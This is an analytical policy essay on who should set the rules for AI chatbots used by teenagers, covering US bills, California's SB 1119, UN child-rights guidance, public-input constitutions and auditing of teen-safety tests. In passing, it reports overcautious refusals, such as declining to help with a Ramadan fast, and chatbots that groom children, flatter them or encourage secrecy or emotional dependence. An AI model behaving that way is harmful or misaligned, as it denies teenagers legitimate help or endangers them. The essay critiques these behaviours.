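The Hawley bill would require companies to freeze existing accounts until their holders proved their age, for instance with government identification, and to recheck ages periodically, according to PolicySoup's summary, *GUARD Act*. A company whose chatbot engaged in sexually explicit content with a minor, or encouraged violence, would face criminal penalties, which K-12 Dive puts at up to $100,000 per offence.

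The U.S. Senate's CHATBOT Act (*Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act*, 2026) would give parents more power than OpenAI does in several ways. A parent could withdraw consent at any time before the teenager turned 18, and the company would have to disable the account. A parent with a family account could also read a full record of the teenager's conversations, which ChatGPT's controls don't allow. If the parents of a fifteen-year-old consented but didn't set up a family account, her settings would stay locked at the strictest level.

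However, none of those settings lets a parent widen what a chatbot will discuss. The hunting family could let their daughter spend more time with ChatGPT and give it a longer memory, but it could still refuse to talk to her about rifles. Cruz's committee says the bill would put parents in charge instead of "Big Tech", and it largely would for time, data and access. But a company's floor could still include as many rules about the content of answers as the company liked, so the bill does little to address the critics' main complaint.

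Even this parent-centred bill now has a small floor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* reports that companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or materially assisting suicide. These requirements are close to the two rules that most easily pass the checklist for floor items. The bill's listed supporters include Concerned Women for America's lobbying arm and the American Federation of Teachers, which seldom agree about how to raise children.

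Neither bill appears to have had a full Senate vote by early December 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April, and the bill tracker Congress Docket shows it joining the Senate's calendar on 11 May. The Commerce Committee passed the CHATBOT Act by voice vote after adopting a substitute text, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in November, in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, that senators hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass child-safety measures, but the measure already attached to that bill concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation. The House passed its own package in June, but its future is unclear because of differences with the Senate, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide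 Clouds Prospects* (2026). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

### Why some conservatives want a limit that parents can't lift

At least one socially conservative group supports a ban that parents cannot waive, although critics of floors often speak for religious parents. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a Washington think tank that works from the Judeo-Christian moral tradition, has drafted such a ban for states to adopt. EPPC's *Model Legislation* (2025) would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, though not from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. It would also let parents sue, with a recommended $10,000 for each violation.

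EPPC's main reason is that parents can't do the job alone. It cites figures that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once, but only 37% of parents know their child has. A parent would have to find and block every app, website and borrowed phone that could give a child access to one. EPPC considers that nearly impossible and wants to put the burden on the companies.

That is a good argument for keeping teenagers out by default, but it doesn't explain why a mother who does know, and has thought about it, shouldn't be allowed to let her son in. A company could check his age, refuse him, and then admit him if she registered an account for him. ITIF notes that an earlier Senate bill, the original CHAT Act, would have worked this way. To justify a ban that parents can't waive, EPPC needs its other claim, that companions are inherently harmful to children because of the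 features that keep them engaged. People who accept that claim will see companions roughly as they see pornography, which EPPC uses as its model, while others will think of helpful uses, such as letting the autistic boy rehearse a first date.

EPPC defines an AI companion by its features, such as humanlike traits and messages the user didn't ask for, and not by what it talks about. It does this partly so that the law can survive a challenge in court, but the definition also keeps the law out of moral disputes. A chatbot that sends a child unprompted messages has that feature whether it discusses scripture or atheism.

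### Objections to the bills

EFF objects to the CHATBOT Act because it would impose one model of parenting. Some parents read everything a child writes and others set a few general rules, but every covered company would have to build the same monitoring system and offer it to parents of 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike. EFF also warns that the stored conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and people looking for evidence in lawsuits. It argues that since no law makes a 17-year-old get permission to borrow a library book, none should make her get permission to ask an AI about the same subject.

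The bill's supporters can answer part of this from its text. A teenager's parents may consent without opening a family account, companies need not demand government identification, and the bill limits how they use data collected to comply. But that limit may not cover the conversation records that a family account must make available. EFF also predicts that companies will check ages anyway, because the bill holds them responsible if they should have realised that a user was a minor. This seems right, since OpenAI already estimates ages without any such law.

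For some teenagers, a parent reading the records would do more harm than a hacker would. A boy who is afraid that his father will learn he is gay can ask ChatGPT about it today without his father reading the answer, but with a family account his father could read it. ITIF makes a similar point about children whose parents don't have their best interests in mind. It still gives the CHATBOT Act partial credit for letting parents adapt an assistant to their child, and asks for controls that are easier to understand and use.

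ITIF is much more hostile to the GUARD Act. It argues that a ban would cut teenagers off from support at hours when nobody else is awake, and that checking everyone's age would take away adults' anonymity. Children often get round bans anyway. ITIF also doubts that anyone can define clearly enough what content rules cover. A law restricting "sexual" conversations with minors might or might not cover a question about sexual orientation, and ITIF would rather leave such judgements to parents than to a company's lawyers.

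Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in response to cases in which AI companions had groomed children or driven them to suicide. When the committee approved it, he shared testimonials from victims' families and said, "No amount of profit justifies the destruction of our families" (Medill, 2026). Such deaths are a strong reason to act against dangerous companions, but we can't tell from them whether a ban would prevent more deaths than strict rules on what companions may say. A teenager who evades the ban may also end up with a product that has no safeguards.

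### California's law, and the companies that helped to shape it

While Congress was debating, California wrote a floor into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

The law combines defaults with fixed rules. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies by default to limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and turn off memory for younger users. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults, so one child's parent can quickly lift the two-hour limit while it stays in place for a friend whose parents never link an account. Companies must let parents block access completely for a child under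 16, but the law doesn't require this for 16- and 17-year-olds.

The fixed rules require reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, and no parent can waive them. Several would easily pass the checklist, such as the rules against encouraging self-harm or producing sexual abuse material. The case is weaker for the rules against a chatbot claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or using praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Two people reading the same conversation could easily disagree about whether the praise was disproportionate. ITIF had complained about an earlier draft that barred "excessively sycophantic" replies, and the final wording is hardly clearer.

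On two subjects, though, the legislators wrote narrower rules than OpenAI did. The law bars a chatbot from encouraging a child to get round parental controls or hide her use of the chatbot. It doesn't require the chatbot to refuse to help her hide "unsafe behaviour", so it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a secret boyfriend is unsafe. The law also defines disordered eating by widely adopted clinical standards, which should make it harder to treat an ordinary Ramadan fast as a disorder, though a cautious company could still refuse to help with one.

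Under the text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, which protects a child who is suicidal because of what happens at home. If it does notify the parent, it must tell the child. The guarantee is therefore better designed than press summaries suggest, such as Lecher's statement that companies must alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

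None of the 14 rules mentions religion, gender identity or politics. California's legislators mostly chose not to use the law to settle disputes over these subjects, but legislators elsewhere may do so. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. Voters in Oklahoma might take a very different view of a floor that Californians regard as neutral, and they can elect legislators to write another.

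The public can also see more of how a law is made than of how OpenAI amends its Model Spec. The Legislature held hearings, published amendments and recorded its votes. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists seven hearings and floor sessions on the bill, with 89 minutes of discussion in total, which isn't much for a law with 14 fixed rules. The Senate approved the final version by 39 votes to none. A unanimous legislature can overlook a small minority's objections as easily as a company can.

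The law also adds to the pressure OpenAI already felt to be cautious. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm. The law provides no penalties or damages for a chatbot's refusal to help a healthy girl plan her fast. The provision that comes closest to covering such a refusal requires companies to assess the risk of unlawful discrimination against children.

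KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists fought a similar bill that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure that largely restated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026), while Common Sense Media proposed a tougher one. The two organisations merged their measures in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the joint version covered emotional dependency, simulated romance, parental controls and advertising aimed at children. LAist reported that other advocates objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI alone.

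The Legislature eventually acted. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026), leading a coalition of business groups, had opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but said the Legislature was the right place to settle the question because everyone affected could take part. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support on 28 August, three days before the final votes.

By then the company already followed much of what the bill required. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, pointed to the Under-18 Principles' rules on romance, emotional dependence and sentience, which the bill also covers. This suggests another reason for the language rules OpenAI announced in August. It had publicly backed a measure with similar terms in January, so it may have adopted the rules partly because it expected the law to require them. OpenAI could support the law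 without having to change much, while rivals that had done less would have to catch up.

The law most clearly suits OpenAI on memory. ChatGPT saves memories for teenagers by default in most places. The law switches memory off for children under 16 but seems to let companies leave it on for older teenagers if they add certain safeguards. In its letter, OpenAI (2026) calls memory integral to a safe experience and praises policymakers for seeking to preserve it. OpenAI doesn't say there who proposed the exception. There may be a good case for it, since an assistant can respond better to a teenager in despair if it remembers that they felt the same way last week. But a parent can't tell from the statute whether lawmakers made the exception because they thought it was right for children or as a concession to a company.

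From July 2027, California will let companies use a child's personal information only for a few purposes, such as providing the service, keeping users safe and complying with the law. Training new models on a teenager's chats will be hard to fit into that list, so the default OpenAI switched on in 2026 may become illegal there, even when parents don't mind it.

Google seems to have lobbied more states. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho and found them structurally alike. All but one exempted chatbots built into another service. The campaign group Tech Oversight alleges in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot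 Bill* that Google's lobbyists wrote the Colorado bill. Similar wording in six states is good evidence of a common source, but not of which company supplied it.

The exemption would be hard to defend on grounds of child safety, because a thirteen-year-old in despair is in the same danger whether she types into a stand-alone chatbot or one built into a larger product. Critics who don't want companies to set the floor should therefore look at who drafted the bill before they support a statute instead.

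### A code that industry drafts and a regulator approves

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, industry associations draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, registers them if they give the community appropriate protection. If a draft falls short, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. In September 2025 she registered codes that cover AI companions, and they took effect in March 2026. Services that could expose children to sexual content or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating must check users' ages or otherwise keep that material from children. The duty depends on the user's age, so a parent's consent doesn't lift it. Fines can reach A$49.5 million.

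Under this arrangement, companies openly write the first draft and the regulator can reject it. The process draws on the companies' technical knowledge, and a regulator can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend an Act. Families still get little say. They can comment on a draft during public consultation, but they don't elect the Commissioner, and when competing companies agree on a code, their products differ in one less way, which leaves families less choice.

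### What parents can challenge in court

American parents have constitutional rights over their children's upbringing, and the case law contains something like a harm threshold. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. The Court held that parents could choose a private or religious school because the child "is not the mere creature of the State". In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. It relied heavily on the Amish community's long history of self-sufficiency, but said that states may limit parents' decisions that endanger a child's health or safety.

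The US Supreme Court applied this limit on parental authority in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). The state had convicted a Jehovah's Witness under its child labour laws for taking her nine-year-old niece, who was in her legal care, to offer religious magazines on the street. The Court upheld the conviction even though both the woman and her niece regarded the work as a religious duty. It reasoned that parents' freedom to become martyrs themselves does not entitle them to make martyrs of their children.

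The most recent of these cases, *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), is the closest to the dispute about assistants. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, objected to storybooks with gay and transgender characters that teachers used in elementary schools. The school board had stopped letting families opt out. The Court ruled six to three that the board had to let the parents excuse their children while the case continued. It held that a government burdens religious exercise when its teaching seriously threatens to undermine the beliefs that parents want to pass on, and must then justify the burden under the strictest legal standard. The Court considered the children's age and whether the books presented their message neutrally or pressed children to accept it, which is close to the distinction between informing and endorsing.

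The board's defenders argued that parents who disliked the lessons could use a private school or teach their children at home, much as parents who dislike an AI assistant's rules can be told to choose another product. The Court rejected this argument because public education is a public benefit, and a government can't make families give up their religious rights to receive it.

OpenAI can still use that reply, because these rights bind governments, not private companies. If it trained ChatGPT to tell every gay teenager that his church is mistaken, a religious parent would have no claim under *Mahmoud*. She might sue under a state civil rights law such as California's Unruh Act, which bars businesses from discriminating by religion. But the Act generally requires intentional discrimination, so a rule with a neutral aim would probably be lawful even if it burdened Muslim families more than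 others.

If a legislature ordered every assistant to give the same answer, parents would have a much better case, because they could argue that the state was pressing a disputed moral view on their children through every product on the market. They might still lose, since nobody has to use a chatbot and a fifteen-year-old is less impressionable than a six-year-old, but a court would have to hear the argument. A law guaranteeing a crisis line would be far more likely to survive a challenge, because *Prince* and *Yoder* both allow the state to protect a child's life.

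Restrictive laws can also be challenged on free-speech grounds, which don't depend on parents' rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because children have free-speech rights of their own. EPPC expects a similar challenge to its model bill and relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld age checks for pornography websites under a less demanding standard than it used in *Brown*. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a boy's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's answers did.

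The law therefore gives officials a reason to ask companies to adopt contested rules voluntarily. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf but may try to persuade them. If a conversation like OpenAI's with the attorneys general of California and Delaware led to a new floor item, a parent challenging it would first have to prove that the officials had coerced the company. She probably wouldn't know that the conversation had taken place.

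## Child-rights bodies and shared ways of deciding

Parents who trust neither OpenAI nor their legislature might accept a floor based on rules that nearly every government has agreed to. The obvious candidate is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), a treaty that covers almost everyone under 18. It supports some floor items well, but on the questions that divide families, its articles support different answers, and it doesn't rank the articles.

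### What the Convention requires

| Article | What governments must do | How it bears on a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Make the child's best interests "a primary consideration" | Could support almost any protective rule |
| 5 | Respect parents' guidance, in keeping with the child's *evolving capacities* (growing ability to understand and decide) | Supports parental settings, more for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old |
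| 12 | Let children express their views on matters that affect them, and give those views due weight | Supports asking teenagers about the rules |
| 14 | Respect the child's freedom of religion, and parents' right to direct the child in using it | Counts against pressing any outlook on a child |
| 17 | Ensure access to varied information, and encourage guidelines against injurious material | Supports some guarantee items and some restrictive ones |
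| 18 | Recognise that parents have the primary responsibility for upbringing | Supports leaving most choices to families |
| 19 | Protect children from abuse, including abuse by their parents | Supports a helpline that parents can't switch off |

Suppose a sixteen-year-old from a strict church asks ChatGPT what Buddhists believe about suffering, and his parents would rather it didn't answer. Article 17 supports answering him, while Article 18 supports his parents. Article 14 gives some support to both sides, but its wording helps a little in deciding between them. Parents may direct the child "in the exercise of his or her right", so the right belongs to the boy, and his parents' say over how he uses it shrinks as he grows up. They could reasonably ask ChatGPT to explain their church's view first, but it would be hard to describe hiding every other religion from a sixteen-year-old as guidance.

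Best interests carry less weight in the treaty than people often assume. Article 3 makes them "a primary consideration", whereas Article 21, on adoption, makes them "the paramount consideration". Since the drafters used the stronger wording for adoption, the weaker wording in Article 3 was evidently a choice. Article 3 also lists social welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures as the bodies that must apply the principle, but not software companies.

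The Convention also says governments should encourage guidelines that protect children from harmful material, while keeping in mind the child's freedom of expression and the parents' responsibilities. Under Article 13, any restriction on a child's right to seek information must have a basis in law and be necessary for a purpose such as public order or health. OpenAI's limits on firearms information don't breach the Convention, because they are a company's decision and it binds only the governments that have ratified it. But OpenAI couldn't claim the Convention's support for those limits without showing that they are necessary.

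Article 30 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects the right of a child from a religious minority to practise her religion with her community. A rule that made ChatGPT refuse every Muslim girl who asked for help with the Ramadan fast would be hard to reconcile with that right. Her right to health, under Article 24, supports having ChatGPT ask whether she is well enough to fast.

### What the UN's advice adds

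The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a group of eighteen experts, monitors how governments apply the treaty. It also publishes "general comments" on what the treaty means, which carry weight with lawyers but don't bind anyone. Its *General comment No. 25* (2021) deals with children's lives online and explicitly covers AI.

The Committee wants parents to monitor their children in proportion to the risk and to the child's capacities. It warns that monitoring software can stop a child from reaching a helpline, and that privacy may be vital when the parents are the threat. It also recommends that online counselling services for children should not need parental consent. These positions are good support for a guarantee item that gives a helpline's number, but not for ChatGPT acting as the counsellor, because the Committee wants trained people to provide such services under regulated oversight.

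The Committee asks governments both to protect children from harmful content and to limit restrictions on what they can see. Its examples of harmful or untrustworthy material range from pornography to "gender-stereotyped" information, a phrase that might cover what some religious families teach about husbands and wives. But it insists that companies use filters only against harmful material, and that restrictions be lawful, necessary and proportionate. It also says children should be able to learn the reasons for a restriction in language they understand. By that standard, ChatGPT should tell the hunting family's daughter why it won't discuss rifles.

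The Committee strongly supports children's own access to information. It reports that adolescents wanted free, confidential advice online about mental and sexual health, and it asks governments to ensure confidential access to trustworthy health information. This favours guaranteeing children accurate answers about contraception.

However, a company can't simply copy the Committee's wording into rules that parents cannot switch off. The Committee asks governments to ensure that automated systems are not used to "affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". It presumably meant manipulation, but taken literally, this wording would forbid ChatGPT from urging a suicidal boy to call an ambulance.

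The Committee, UNICEF (the UN's children's agency) and other bodies gave more specific advice in the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The statement acknowledges that the Convention doesn't directly address AI. Its examples of harmful content include the promotion of self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and gambling, and it calls for safeguards against "unhealthy emotional attachment" to AI that mimics human interaction. This call is the closest UN support for OpenAI's August rules on emotional dependence, but the statement doesn't specify which safeguards a company should use or whether parents may lift them.

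UNICEF's own advice is more general. Its *Guidance on AI and children*, whose third version appeared in 2025, sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and children's best interests. None of the ten headings mentions parents, although the work behind the guidance included a twelve-country study of children and caregivers. UNICEF published recommendations for chatbot companies alongside its *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), and warned companies not to treat the recommendations as a checklist for complying with national law.

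In July 2026, UNICEF held a workshop in Geneva for 27 experts, with 14 businesses represented. According to UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026), participants saw the absence of a globally recognised baseline as a barrier and repeatedly raised the question of what counts as harmful content for children. They asked for checklists and clearer standards. They also complained that regulators and companies concentrate on safety and neglect other rights, such as access to information. A company that wants to adopt a floor from the child-rights bodies will therefore find principles to weigh, but no agreed list of what the floor should contain.

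### Are child-rights bodies neutral?

The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but is the only UN member that has never ratified it, partly because conservative and home-schooling groups have long argued that it would let officials second-guess parents. Critics of the floor make a similar complaint. If OpenAI cited the Convention to justify a floor item to parents in Texas who share this objection, it would be relying on a treaty that their country has not ratified.

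Governments that ratified the treaty do not agree on whether a teenager may leave their parents' religion. Several ratified it only with *reservations*, statements that exclude or limit a provision. Iraq rejected the first paragraph of Article 14, saying that letting a child change religion conflicts with Islamic law. Saudi Arabia entered a reservation to every article that conflicts with Islamic law. The Holy See said it would interpret the treaty in a way that safeguards parents' rights over education and religion. The Netherlands, by contrast, declared that Article 14 includes a child's freedom to choose a religion once they are mature enough.

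The treaty also reflects particular values. Under Article 29, education should prepare children for life in a spirit of tolerance and "equality of sexes". That favours one answer to the Saudi child who asked ChatGPT whether men are in charge of women. Many people will think that answer is right, but it isn't neutral. The Committee goes further than the text by asking governments to prevent discrimination against gay and transgender children. The treaty's list of prohibited grounds for discrimination doesn't mention sexual orientation or gender identity, though it ends with "other status". The Committee's reading may be sound, but not every government that ratified the treaty would have voted for it.

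Governments nominate the Committee's experts and elect them by secret ballot for four-year terms. Parents have no vote, so the critics who often call the Committee unelected are half right. UNICEF chooses its own advisers. The advisory groups named in its *AI for children* include many academics, a Microsoft policy director and an official from the African Union's development agency. Some members may well be devout, but none is listed as representing a religious body or a parents' association.

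Defenders of these bodies can point out that the treaty has 196 parties, from Iran to Sweden, which is far more agreement than any company could claim for its rules. But the governments ratified the treaty, not the Committee's comments on it, and some of them are not accountable to parents at all.

The defenders have a stronger case on procedure. Anyone can read the treaty, and two-thirds of the parties must accept any amendment. Governments must report on their progress every five years and make the reports widely available at home. Before writing its general comment, the Committee consulted governments and experts in two rounds and asked 709 children in 28 countries about their digital lives. These procedures let parents see what child-rights bodies are committed to and how they might change it, though they don't make the bodies neutral.

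The Convention is most useful for a floor's rules on the gravest harms, where disputes over religion hardly matter. The United States still hasn't ratified the Convention, but in 2002 it ratified an optional protocol to it against the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography. This suggests that agreement is easier to reach on sexual exploitation than on childhood as a whole.

### A short core, and a limit on additions

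A public body could therefore set a short core of floor items and leave the rest to families. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes such a core to European policymakers. It lists five minimum rules for users under 18, which cover nearly the same risks as the Under-18 Principles. Its rule on secrets is broader, because it bars assistants from encouraging teenagers to keep any secret from trusted adults, not only secrets about unsafe behaviour. The blueprint also asks for referrals to helplines for teenagers in distress.

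But a minimum doesn't address the critics' main worry. If every company must adopt five rules and may add fifty, the number of rules parents can't remove can grow just as it does now. The core has to be a maximum as well, so that a company may offer any defaults it likes but needs the public body's approval to add another rule that parents can't remove. This would slow the response to new dangers, unless the body could approve emergency rules quickly. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States, because a company could argue that the government was forcing its product to speak.

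A panel of parents and teenagers could decide the disputed items. Article 12 is a good reason to include the teenagers. The organisers should draw panel members by lot from each religious or moral tradition rather than ask its leaders to send someone, since leaders often hold firmer views than their followers. The teenagers should come from different families than the parents and vote in secret, or some will vote as their parents would like.

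Many of the parents will know little about the product. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), a ten-country report from UNICEF's research office, found that children were over three times as likely as their parents to use AI. Members should therefore spend some time using the assistant before they vote on its rules.

A simple majority would let large groups outvote small ones. A *cross-group agreement rule* instead adds an item to the floor only if groups that usually disagree all accept it.

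### When Anthropic asked the public

The best-known test of such a rule on a language model took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults how an AI should behave. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

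Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote, and it found two. It then scores each statement by *group-aware consensus*. Leaving out a small correction for groups with few votes, the score is the share of each group that agrees, multiplied together:

score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

Group-aware consensus scores a rule by multiplying together the share of each group that accepts it. In a population of 1,000 people split into groups of 900 and 100, a rule accepted by 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one has 875 supporters but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A rule that 80% of each group accepts has 800 supporters and scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Group-aware consensus therefore ranks the second rule higher, although the first would win a majority vote.

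The researchers turned widely accepted statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The researchers left out some statements because the public disagreed about them, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

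Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two scored about equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The public's model was less biased on a test of stereotypes covering nine social categories. The exercise had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's released product. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and in 2025 changed parts of its Model Spec in response.

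Anthropic's exercise shows that a company can collect rules from the public and train a competent model on them, but it would need changes before it could decide which child-safety rules parents cannot switch off. It included no teenagers. It also grouped participants by how they voted, and a minority that makes up 1% of the population would supply about ten of 1,000 participants, too few to stand out as a group. A panel meant to protect small religious minorities has to define its groups in advance, and whoever defines them gains some power over the result.

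### Three disputed items before a panel

A hypothetical panel has 48 people in four groups of twelve: religious parents, secular parents, teenagers from religious homes and teenagers from secular homes. An item enters the floor only if at least nine members of every group accept it. The panel considers a helpline for teenagers who report danger at home, OpenAI's proposed rule on secrets, and accurate answers to direct questions about contraception. The votes below are invented.

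| Item | Religious parents | Secular parents | Teenagers, religious homes | Teenagers, secular homes | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline for danger at home | 9 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 44 | Enters |
| No encouragement to keep secrets from trusted adults | 11 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 28 | Drops out |
| Accurate answers about contraception | 4 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 37 | Drops out |

All three items would have passed by simple majority. The helpline item also passes under the panel's rule, perhaps because the draft only has ChatGPT give a phone number, without commenting on the parents.

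The rule on secrets fails because most of the teenagers can think of a secret that an adult has no right to know. If a gay boy asks whether to tell his father this week, answering "perhaps wait until you feel safe" encourages him to keep a secret. The panel could redraft the rule to name specific dangers, and might then accept it.

The item on contraception is harder to fix. Some of the eight religious parents who reject it might accept different wording, but others don't want a chatbot to answer such questions at all. The item therefore becomes a default, meaning that ChatGPT answers questions about contraception unless a parent turns the answers off. For most families this changes nothing. The company also can't be accused of imposing its own view of sex on the religious families, which is the purpose of the cross-group rule.

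### When a minority can block a protection

When a guarantee is blocked, the girls whose parents turn the answers off lose out. Nine of the twelve teenagers from religious homes, the group most likely to need the guarantee, voted for it. Eight parents, none of whom would ever have had to ask the question, blocked it. Blocking a guarantee leaves parents free to turn the answers off, so it isn't a compromise between parents and children.

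Rejecting the helpline item could put a child in danger. It got exactly the nine votes it needed from the religious parents. If one of them had changed his mind, the item would have failed despite having 43 supporters out of 48, and a father who beats his son could have switched the number off. UNICEF Innocenti reports that one in ten of the children it surveyed asks AI for advice about things that worry them, so a frightened boy could plausibly turn to an AI assistant for help.

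Adding more groups makes the panel fairer to small traditions but also makes protections more likely to be blocked. If each group has a 90% chance of accepting a sound protection, and the groups decide independently, four groups will all accept it about 66% of the time and eight groups about 43% of the time. The social network X has a similar problem with Community Notes, its system for correcting misleading posts. A note appears only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, and most proposed notes never appear.

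Lowering the threshold would save some protections, but it would also let the panel overrule small minorities more often, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. Limiting what the panel can block would be better. A public body could put protections against death, abuse and sexual exploitation in the core, where no group has a veto, and let the panel improve their wording. The cross-group rule would then apply to all other proposed additions.

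This works well for restrictive items. If the panel blocks a ban on terms of endearment, parents who want the ban can still have it as a setting. It works less well for guarantee items, because a teenager can't turn a setting back on after her parents have turned it off. The panel could give teenagers' votes more weight on guarantee items, but religious parents would then have less reason to take part.

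Contraception would still be outside the core, and some girls would get no answer. The body that writes the core would also overrule some parents, just as OpenAI does now. A father who thinks his son should call a priest instead of a helpline would have no veto on that question, and the organisers should tell him so before he agrees to join the panel.

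## Auditing a floor and controlling changes to it

A panel or a regulator can approve a well-worded rule and still not know how it works in practice. If ChatGPT refuses to help healthy girls plan a Ramadan fast, the cause may be the rule, the model's training or a classifier, and most of the girls won't complain. Someone outside OpenAI has to look for such failures, and that takes more material than the company currently publishes.

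### What an auditor needs

| Material | What the auditor does with it | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of every rule, including classifier policies | Reads the floor item by item | The Under-18 Principles and six teen policies, but not all its internal policies |
| The reason and evidence for each item | Checks that the harm is serious and that the rule should reduce it | General explanations in its announcements |
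| Version history | Sees what changed and when | Dated editions of the Model Spec |
| Test sets | Repeats the company's tests | Scores and descriptions, but not the full sets |
| Rate of missed harms | Finds dangers the floor lets through | Scores on deliberately hard cases |
| Rate of wrong refusals | Finds harmless requests the floor blocks | No figure for teenagers in its August or September 2026 results |

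A *missed harm* is a dangerous request that the assistant helps with, and a *wrong refusal* is a harmless request that it turns down. An assistant that refuses everything misses no harms, so the missed-harm rate alone would favour a useless product. Suppose 100,000 teenagers each send ChatGPT one request about food or fasting, and 1,000 of the requests are dangerous. If it misses 10% of the dangerous requests and refuses 5% of the harmless ones, it gives dangerous help to 100 teenagers and wrongly refuses 4,950. People need both rates to judge that trade-off. Some would accept it because a few teenagers might die without a strict rule, while others would want a better rule.

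OpenAI has its own reason to count wrong refusals, because its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits it to treating teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them like adults. A model that lectures a healthy girl about anorexia breaks that commitment but would still pass a test that checks only for dangerous answers.

The company shouldn't publish every test prompt. Developers could train their models to pass those prompts and little else, and some teenagers would learn which phrasings get through. The company could give the auditor the full set in confidence and publish a sample. The auditor should also write new prompts that the company hasn't seen.

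The tests have to cover the product as well as the model, using teen accounts with every parental control at its most permissive setting. They also have to cover cases where OpenAI gets a user's age wrong. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media welcomed OpenAI's new safety tests but said outsiders don't know how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. A missed-harm rate that covers only correctly identified teenagers leaves out some of those who may be most at risk.

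### OpenAI's published results

A *system card* is a report on a model's tests that a developer publishes when releasing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, was the company's first with separate results for users under 18. OpenAI drew some of its most challenging examples from real use and scored how well each model followed the company's standards for teenagers. The table compares the model then in ChatGPT with the two that replaced it.

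| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

The score for eating disorders rose by 17 points, but about one reply in five still fell short. OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose, so this is not the failure rate for all teenagers who ask ChatGPT about food. Emotional reliance was the only category in which both new models scored slightly lower than the old one, and twelve days later OpenAI announced stricter rules on it.

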